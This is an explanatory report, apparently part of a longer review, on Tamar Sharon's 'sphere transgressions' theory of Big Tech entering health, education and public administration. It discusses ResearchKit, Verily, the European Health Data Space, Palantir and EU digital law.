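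Medical results from the cohort make this plausible. *Virtual exam for Parkinson's disease enables frequent and reliable remote measurements* describes a substudy that enrolled 370 participants, whom the watch guided through a movement test in the clinic and, unsupervised, at home. The tremor study found that measurements from daily life were sensitive to the progression of early disease. Tremor varies from hour to hour, and a neurologist who sees a patient once a year observes it only briefly, so continuous measurement could eventually help doctors tell sooner whether a drug is working.

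The more accurate the watch's measure, the stronger the medical case for adopting it and the more influence its owner gains. But accuracy alone does not make research dependent on Verily. The researchers collected raw motion data of a kind that other companies' watches can also record. If they publish their methods and other groups can reproduce the results on other devices, Parkinson's research will not depend on Verily. Sharon's worry about dependence is justified if the measure works only with Verily's hardware or unpublished software.

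### Apple's ResearchKit

Apple's route into medical research requires even less data. In March 2015 the company released ResearchKit, open-source software for building iPhone apps that run medical studies. Its three core parts handle informed consent, questionnaires and "active tasks", in which the phone measures the participant with sensors such as the accelerometer, gyroscope and microphone. Researchers can also change the code and, with permission, use health data already stored on a participant's phone or Apple Watch. *Feasibility, adherence and usability of an observational digital health study* describes Labs Without Walls, an app that one team built with ResearchKit to study ageing among Australians aged 18 to 84. Sharon noted in 2021 that Yale, Stanford and Mount Sinai Hospital had also used ResearchKit.

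Apple gains if the iPhone becomes a normal tool for clinical research, even if the company never sees or handles the data these apps collect. Sharon therefore uses ResearchKit as an example of expansion that would pass a privacy review. Relying on ResearchKit alone also limits whose health researchers can study, because its apps run on Apple's devices and exclude everyone with another kind of phone.

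For *Sphere transgressions in medical research* (2024), Marthe Stevens, a member of the Digital Good team, interviewed medical researchers in the Netherlands and the United States who were using ResearchKit. The paper also criticises the project's own theory. Stevens argues that the idea of sphere transgressions risks a simplistic picture in which Big Tech colonises medical research and influence runs in only one direction. The researchers she interviewed responded actively to ResearchKit, welcoming it, resisting it and finding ways of "making do" with it.

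Stevens takes this phrase from the French scholar Michel de Certeau, who studied how people use things that others have designed and control. He called their methods "tactics". A tenant, for instance, cannot rebuild a rented flat but can arrange it in ways the landlord never planned.

Earlier work at Radboud, separate from Stevens's interviews, illustrates how researchers can accept Apple's tools and use them for a purpose they have chosen. Apple presented ResearchKit as easy to use, but the developers of a platform called REach pointed out in *Utilizing Consumer Technology (Apple's ResearchKit) for Medical Studies by Patients and Researchers* that a medical team may still need a programmer. They built REach on ResearchKit to let researchers, and even patients, set up their own studies.

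Stevens's criticism is fair. In Sharon's contact-tracing case, a company refused and governments gave way, and it is easy to assume the same pattern in cases where it doesn't apply. A medical researcher who chooses ResearchKit, changes it and decides what to measure is still exercising medical expertise, which counts against the idea that technical expertise simply displaces it.

Stevens's study counts less against the theory's moral claim than against its description of a transgression. De Certeau's tactics are what people resort to when somebody else owns the place. A researcher may work around every limitation of Apple's software and still have to rebuild her app if Apple changes the phone. Showing that less powerful people are ingenious does not answer Walzer's question of who has power over medical research and on what grounds.

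Her approach is useful in practice because researchers' tactics can reveal what they need. If they put up with an awkward tool because it is the only affordable way to reach participants at home, a public funder could pay for a better one. Stevens thinks such knowledge can strengthen medical research, which is more constructive than telling researchers to keep Apple out.

Interviews suit this purpose because even a few researchers who adapt ResearchKit can refute the claim that researchers merely submit to it, and talking to them is probably the only way to learn why they adapt it. But interviews can't show how common each response is, or whether the tactics limit Apple's influence. That would take a comparison over several years of what researchers study, whom they recruit and how easily they can change tools. Stevens also interviewed people who were using ResearchKit, which leaves out those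 who considered it and rejected it, the group most likely to have resisted.

iHub cites the study as evidence that medical professionals, like the governments that wanted tracing apps, help to bring technology companies in. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, add that this demand deserves as much scrutiny as the companies' own plans. That is sensible advice, though Stevens's interviews describe something more reluctant than a welcome.

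### The European Health Data Space

Individual hospitals and researchers chose to involve Verily and Apple in these studies. The European Health Data Space (EHDS), which the European Commission proposed in 2022, will instead set rules for the whole EU. It is meant to support care, by letting a doctor in one member state read a patient's summary or prescription from another, and "secondary use", the reuse of health data for research, innovation and policymaking. According to *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space*, organisations that hold health data will have a legal duty to share them for secondary use if certain conditions are met. Researchers will apply to national access bodies rather than to each hospital. Companies can apply too, so the technology industry has an interest in the details.

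Digital Good studied technology companies' lobbying and other involvement in drafting the law, and CORDIS names Microsoft and Huawei as examples. The project lists no paper devoted to the lobbying, and its summary of findings does not attribute any provision of the law to lobbying. It is unsurprising that companies lobbied, and this does not show that they got what they wanted.

Marelli, Stevens, Sharon and a Leuven colleague held a workshop in Leuven on 25 October 2022, partly funded by Digital Good. It led to a short policy comment on the law itself by 17 authors, "The European health data space: Too big to succeed?" (Marelli, Stevens and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the law, as proposed, would not achieve its stated aims, would weaken safeguards for patients and citizens, and would give health professionals an unsustainable amount of administrative work at the expense of patient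 care. They did not reject the idea of a European data space, but thought the proposal needed significant changes to deliver the promised benefits.

The point about administrative work is the most relevant to the project's theory because it applies even when no technology company is involved. If nurses and doctors spend more of the day recording data in a form that others can reuse, the needs of data management have begun to reorganise medicine, whoever ends up with the data. Stevens and colleagues make a similar observation about digital patient records, which changed medical professionals' work whether or not anyone sold the information.

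These predictions were about a draft, so the criticisms do not automatically apply to the final regulation, which the EU adopted in February 2025 after long negotiations. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of it does not yet apply. In April 2026 the EU published rules for setting up the EHDS Board, where member states and the Commission will coordinate, according to EuropaLov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet*. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to adopt the main implementing rules. Some provisions on secondary use also start to apply on that date, including those on application forms and secure environments for processing data, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*.

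All member states are due to exchange patient summaries and electronic prescriptions in March 2029, and *Secondary Use of Health Data in Canada and the European Union* puts full implementation in the 2030s. Nobody can yet measure how much work the system makes for hospitals, or how much of the data will be requested by technology companies.

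## From health to every public sector, 2022 to 2026

The European Health Data Space covers only health, but the companies Sharon's team was following had also moved into schools, farming, finance, transport and public administration. Walzer's rule against converting advantages applies in those sectors as much as in medicine. In 2022 the team began collecting examples from all these sectors, and in 2024 it published a general version of the theory.

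### A public record of expansion

At a conference in May 2022, Sharon presented Sphere Transgression Watch, a website that shows which technology companies have entered which parts of society, and when. It covers nine companies: Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, Palantir, IBM, Meta, Alphabet and 23andMe. In *Thinking beyond privacy*, based on Sharon's talk and an interview with her, Riemens writes that users can look at one sector or follow one company across several, and that a timeline shows how the companies' presence changes. The display draws on a database of examples, and other researchers can email more to the team. At the launch, Radboud University's *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies* described the data as "not yet complete".

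The site is useful for finding cases and seeing how many sectors one company has reached. Counting its entries proves much less, because the number depends on what companies announce and what contributors notice. A team that specialises in health will probably find more examples in health than in farming. A small pilot can also count as one entry, the same as a contract that covers a whole country's hospitals.

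A company's presence in a sector is not enough for a transgression. It must have gained power there by using an advantage from elsewhere. This test is especially hard to apply to 23andMe, which started out selling DNA tests, so it is unclear which sphere it left to enter health.

Sharon acknowledged to Riemens that research was still needed on how to identify a sphere transgression. In a talk summarised by the Institute for Advanced Study in Amsterdam (2022), she described spheres as a somewhat heuristic concept and said that finding a transgression should at least be a "red flag" that prompts a closer look. That is a sensible way to use the database, but a weaker claim than the charge of tyranny in her 2020 lecture.

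### The sphere of the digital

Stevens and colleagues set out the general theory in 2024, in the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. They wanted to add to the two usual criticisms of Big Tech, which concern privacy and market power. The contact-tracing case had already shown the limits of the privacy criticism. They argue that market power helps explain how the companies enter new sectors, but hospitals and schools also seek them out for their technical skill.

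To account for this, they add a "sphere of the digital" to Walzer's list. Its goods are digital products and expertise, which are distributed according to a form of merit. Companies that make the best software and cloud services may fairly lead this sphere. But governments and professionals now look to technology for help with staff shortages in hospitals and schools, the ecological footprint of farming and other problems. Digital expertise has therefore become a dominant good in Walzer's sense. A company that excels at software can gain influence over how children learn without having to show that it understands teaching.

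Jeroen van den Hoven and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Stevens and colleagues credit, had already applied Walzer to information. They were concerned with data leaving their original sphere, as when a medical record reaches an employer. *FuturICT* (2012), a paper on the ethics of information technology, takes the same approach, treating many privacy violations as improper transfers of personal data between spheres. The Radboud theory is concerned instead with a company's expertise crossing from one sphere to another.

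Stevens and colleagues acknowledge the objection that digital technology is a layer running through every sphere rather than a sphere of its own. They say they cannot fully answer it in the article, but they defend the separate sphere as a useful heuristic because it draws attention to risks beyond privacy and market power.

*Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022) also starts from Walzer but locates the problem in the software. Machine learning systems look for patterns across data from many spheres, so someone's shopping might affect her chance of getting a loan. On this view, keeping technology companies out of medicine would not be enough, because a hospital's own software could also draw on data from other spheres. The remedy would be to limit which data a system may combine.

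The added digital sphere also lacks a rule for who should receive its goods. Walzer's rule for medicine determines who should receive care, but the rule of merit determines only which companies deserve to lead. Phones and cloud storage mostly go to whoever pays for them, so the digital sphere looks rather like a part of the market. The theory could probably do without this sphere. Its core argument is that a few companies hold most of a good that everyone now wants, and that this good gives them influence over other things.

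Stevens and colleagues concede in a footnote that manipulative and unlawful treatment of customers contributed to the companies' position, as did buying up smaller rivals. They reply that the companies' success can be seen as primarily merit-based, and that many people see it that way. This reply is weak, because many people could be wrong. Rathenau Instituut's *From digital dependence to digital autonomy* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the companies earned their position. Platforms have very low marginal costs, so they can expand easily, and the established ones keep growing until one takes the whole market. A company that was slightly better at the start could end up with a lead out of proportion to its merit.

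This matters little to the theory, because Walzer objects to the conversion however the advantage was gained. The institute lists expertise alongside money, computing power and data as a resource that helps the companies enter new markets. In most cases a company has all four, which makes it hard to tell how much of its influence comes from expertise.

In the 2024 paper, Stevens and colleagues argue that digitalization can change a sector even when nobody is trying to make a profit, because technology itself promotes efficiency, standardization and control, which may conflict with the sector's purpose. If they are right, public ownership would not solve the problem, since a hospital that replaced Microsoft's software with a free program written by civil servants could still require the same paperwork.

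Their example from education is less convincing on this point. Google awards "Reference School" certificates to schools that make outstanding use of its products, and it runs training programmes for teachers. Google therefore gains influence over teaching as well as supplying software, but the profit motive is easy to see.

### Courts, hospitals and schools

The special issue contains eight articles and a commentary. Nearly all the contributors had attended the team's workshops in 2022, so the issue is more an exploration of the theory than an independent test of it. Some contributors still found cases that fit the theory badly.

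One such sector is law, where Ortolani (2023), in *Smell test*, distinguishes two ways for technology companies to enter dispute resolution. They can help modernise the existing courts, which he calls facilitation, or replace them with their own adjudicative bodies, which he calls disruption. Facilitation is a transgression of technology into law, while disruption, he argues, is ultimately a "counter-transgression" of law into the digital sphere. Facebook's Oversight Board, for instance, brings legal expertise and values into the running of a technology company.

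This classification is surprising, since replacing the courts sounds like the more serious intrusion. One could equally describe the Oversight Board as a company taking over the work of judges. But if Ortolani is right, one sphere's influence can sometimes improve another.

The team acknowledges on the front page of Sphere Transgression Watch that transgressions "may be beneficial". The British contact-tracing app fits that description and poses no problem for Walzer's theory. Ortolani's case is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it is not obvious that lawyers wrong anyone by making a technology company follow fair procedures. If that also counts as a transgression, the word means only a movement between spheres, and judging the movement requires another standard.

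Lanzing (2024), in *Traveling technology and perverted logics*, applies the theory to Palantir, an American data company that built its reputation in security. Human rights organisations severely criticised it in 2019 for its work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that carries out deportations. During the pandemic it moved into health, with software to monitor the spread of COVID-19. Lanzing argues that critics who worry only about data protection miss the risks that the public may get nothing back, that Palantir may become dominant, and that health services may come to depend on it. She also thinks Palantir is a particularly pernicious case, because its technology served an exclusionary politics in security and may bring that way of thinking into medicine.

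Cost of Living, a blog on the sociology of health, makes a similar argument about Palantir's contract with Britain's NHS. Security agencies used network analysis to find people whose contacts or behaviour resembled those of known terrorists, and police forces later bought similar technology for predictive policing. The blog suggests that the "hidden logics" of such software "perhaps" encourage a more suspicious approach to managing health. The "perhaps" is warranted, because a system for scheduling operations need not treat patients as suspects just because its maker once worked for the police. Showing that it does would take evidence of how the hospital uses it.

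An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia defends the contract by pointing to how Palantir won it. It describes an 18-month open competition with 30 independent evaluators, held because information about beds, tests and surgery schedules was scattered across the NHS. This is a good answer to suspicions of favouritism, but Lanzing is concerned about the power a company gains after winning on the quality of its software, which is what merit means in the digital sphere. The competition does show that the health service decided what it wanted to buy. Whether Palantir gains power over medicine will depend largely on whether the NHS can switch to another supplier when the contract ends.

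Lanzing's argument about exclusionary politics also concerns values from security, which was already a separate sphere, so the argument would hold even if there were no sphere of the digital.

In education, *Transgressing local, national, global spheres* (Kerssens and Van Dijck, 2023) traced the history of Bingel, a learning program for Dutch primary schools. Its publisher, Malmberg, had supplied those schools since 1886 and knew their curriculum well. From 2012 it faced competition from start-ups whose software adapted exercises to each child. Malmberg lacked the technical expertise to build such a system quickly, so in 2014 its Finnish parent company, Sanoma, contracted the New York firm Knewton to supply the adaptive technology, which ran on Amazon's cloud. When Bingel came out in 2019, teachers saw a product from a familiar Dutch publisher and had no need to know about the American companies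 behind it.

This is an example of digital expertise as a dominant good, since a publisher with more than a century of experience in schools had to look abroad for something it could not make. Adaptive software also works better with data from many pupils, so each classroom that uses it helps improve a company's product. Kerssens and Van Dijck point out that the product improves even when the data is anonymised.

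In 2021, however, Malmberg announced that it would replace Knewton with technology that its parent company, Sanoma, had developed. A publisher with a large parent company could therefore reverse its dependence, though a single school would have found this much harder. Kerssens and Van Dijck are most interested in the boundaries between public education and the market and between local schools and global firms. These boundaries are also closer to the hostile worlds picture than to Walzer's many spheres.

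The special issue also covers a case outside Europe, in an article by López Solano and Castañeda on the French security company IDEMIA. Colombia's civil registry uses IDEMIA's privately owned system to identify citizens. Stevens and colleagues summarise the article as a study of how and when certain transgressions between the public and private sectors are possible.

### What European law misses

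If the theory is right, privacy and competition laws will leave part of the problem unaddressed. In *Regulating Big Tech expansionism* (2023), Sharon and Gellert tested this against the European Union's digital laws and identified three risks: public services may get no fair return on what they contribute, companies may reshape sectors to suit their own interests, and the public may come to depend on those companies for basic goods. They think EU law does not properly address these risks, for reasons given in IViR's announcement of a lecture Sharon gave on the article in Amsterdam (*Regulating Big Tech expansionism*, 2023).

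They argue that the EU focuses on data protection, although data are not always at stake. The GDPR is therefore of little use in a case like Apple's ResearchKit.

The EU also concentrates on civil and political rights, while Sharon and Gellert think social and economic rights, such as those to health care and education, may be in greater danger. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mainly with illegal content and other harms on online platforms, and was not meant to determine who sets a hospital's priorities. The AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, became law in 2024, though most of its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Its high-risk category includes some uses of AI in public services, such as in schools and in decisions about benefits. But a school can still become dependent on the supplier of a system that is safe, accurate and fair to each pupil.

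Their last reason concerns fair markets, the aim of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. In their view, health and education need protection from the logic of markets, and from digital logic too, rather than being treated as markets that need fairer competition. More competition might give a school three cloud companies to choose from, but all three might want to change teaching in the same way.

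This seems to dismiss the DMA too quickly. A duty to open up phones at least targets the kind of power that Apple used against Britain's first contact-tracing app. But the law's effects look modest so far. PPC Land's *DMA gains Firefox 6 million EU users but leaves Google 90 dominant* (2026) reports on a June 2026 study by Jan Blockx, a competition scholar at the University of Antwerp. He found that the DMA strengthens Europe's digital sovereignty, its control over its own technology, only in narrow circumstances.

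The wider debate has also changed. Creatives Unite's *Digital sovereignty* describes a possible shift in the EU from regulating the internet to building its own technology. *European Digital Sovereignty*, an article in the Network Law Review, argues that regulation has so far failed to enable Brussels to govern digital matters effectively. It also notes pressure from Amazon's cloud business to process even public-sector data outside Europe.

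European technology would reduce dependence on American companies, which is part of one of the three risks Sharon and Gellert identify. It would do little about the other two, because a Dutch or French supplier can also overcharge the public for products built with public data, or organise nursing around what is easy to measure. The European Health Data Space is closer to what Sharon wants in that it is a law for a particular sector, but its main purpose is to make health data easier to share and reuse.

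Sharon has said less about what should replace the current approach. She told Riemens that she wanted stricter conditions for the companies and "digitalization without marketization". She left open whether public sectors can work with the companies in ways that are not transgressive, which a health minister would need to know before signing a software contract.

### Work after the grant

Linnet Taylor and her colleagues in the Global Data Justice project drew on the Radboud theory to develop the notion of "sector transgressions" in their work on technology companies in the pandemic. *Transgressive Tech* (2026), a short collection of essays by writers from four continents, is also about this notion. Its cases include border control in Greece, digital payments in India, and COVID apps in Colombia that displaced the public health surveillance system.

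The essays are mainly about democratic legitimacy and accountability, and how emergencies weaken oversight. The change from "sphere" to "sector" may make the idea easier to use across countries. Walzer's rules depend on what a society understands a good to mean, which can be hard to establish, but anyone can check whether a ministry put a contract out to tender.

In *Defending the Medical Sphere*, Trappenburg (2025) argues that Walzer's own theory was highly valuable from the 1980s to the early 2000s, when markets were spreading everywhere, because it helped preserve the principle that medical care should go to those who need it. But other norms of the profession disappeared in the same period, such as the rule that doctors should not advertise. Walzer's theory did little to protect these norms because they do not concern who gets what.

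The Radboud theory has the same gap. Walzer's rule gives grounds for condemning a company that turns software into power over a hospital. It is much less useful for judging a computer system that leaves the distribution of care unchanged but gives doctors less time to talk to patients. Yet Stevens and colleagues mean this second kind of change when they warn that digitalization can transform medicine without a profit motive.

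Trappenburg also defends the boundaries between spheres against governments. Policymakers increasingly want civil servants to deal with all of a citizen's problems together. She thinks it is safer for each agency to see people from one angle, because this prevents abuses of power. An official who handles a family's debts, benefits and schooling could put a great deal of pressure on the family. Her argument also counts against joined-up government databases, even those that involve no technology company.

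Sharon has received €1.2 million to continue her work through the Ammodo Science Award, which she and her colleagues at iHub won for research on digitalization and public values. Radboud University's *Ammodo Science Award for Tamar Sharon and iHub* lists plans to study surveillance after the pandemic, discrimination by algorithms, and how employees experience working with AI. Her language about AI has become firmer. The team's website had said only that technology companies may reshape public sectors. In an endorsement printed with the edited volume *Governing the Digital Society*, she writes that platforms and AI "are compromising the missions of our public sectors". She gives no evidence there, though a book endorsement is not the place for it.

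In February 2026, Sharon won a Vici grant from NWO, the Dutch research council, for DigiPub, a project that will study health, education and public administration. According to iHub's *Prof. Tamar Sharon Awarded Prestigious NWO VICI Grant* (2026), she thinks it is still unclear what digital sovereignty should mean in different public sectors. She also finds the usual talk of "public values" too general, because digitalization threatens different things in each sector, such as personal development in schools and continuity of care in hospitals.

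The plan separates "autonomy" from "integrity", which the earlier theory tended to conflate. A sector loses its autonomy when it comes to depend on Big Tech and democratic oversight weakens, and its integrity when efficiency or convenience displaces its core values. Walzer's ban on conversion deals mainly with autonomy, so to account for integrity Sharon plans to draw on several traditions in moral philosophy that divide society into spheres. DigiPub is also supposed to produce recommendations and assessment tools for practitioners, policymakers and technology developers.
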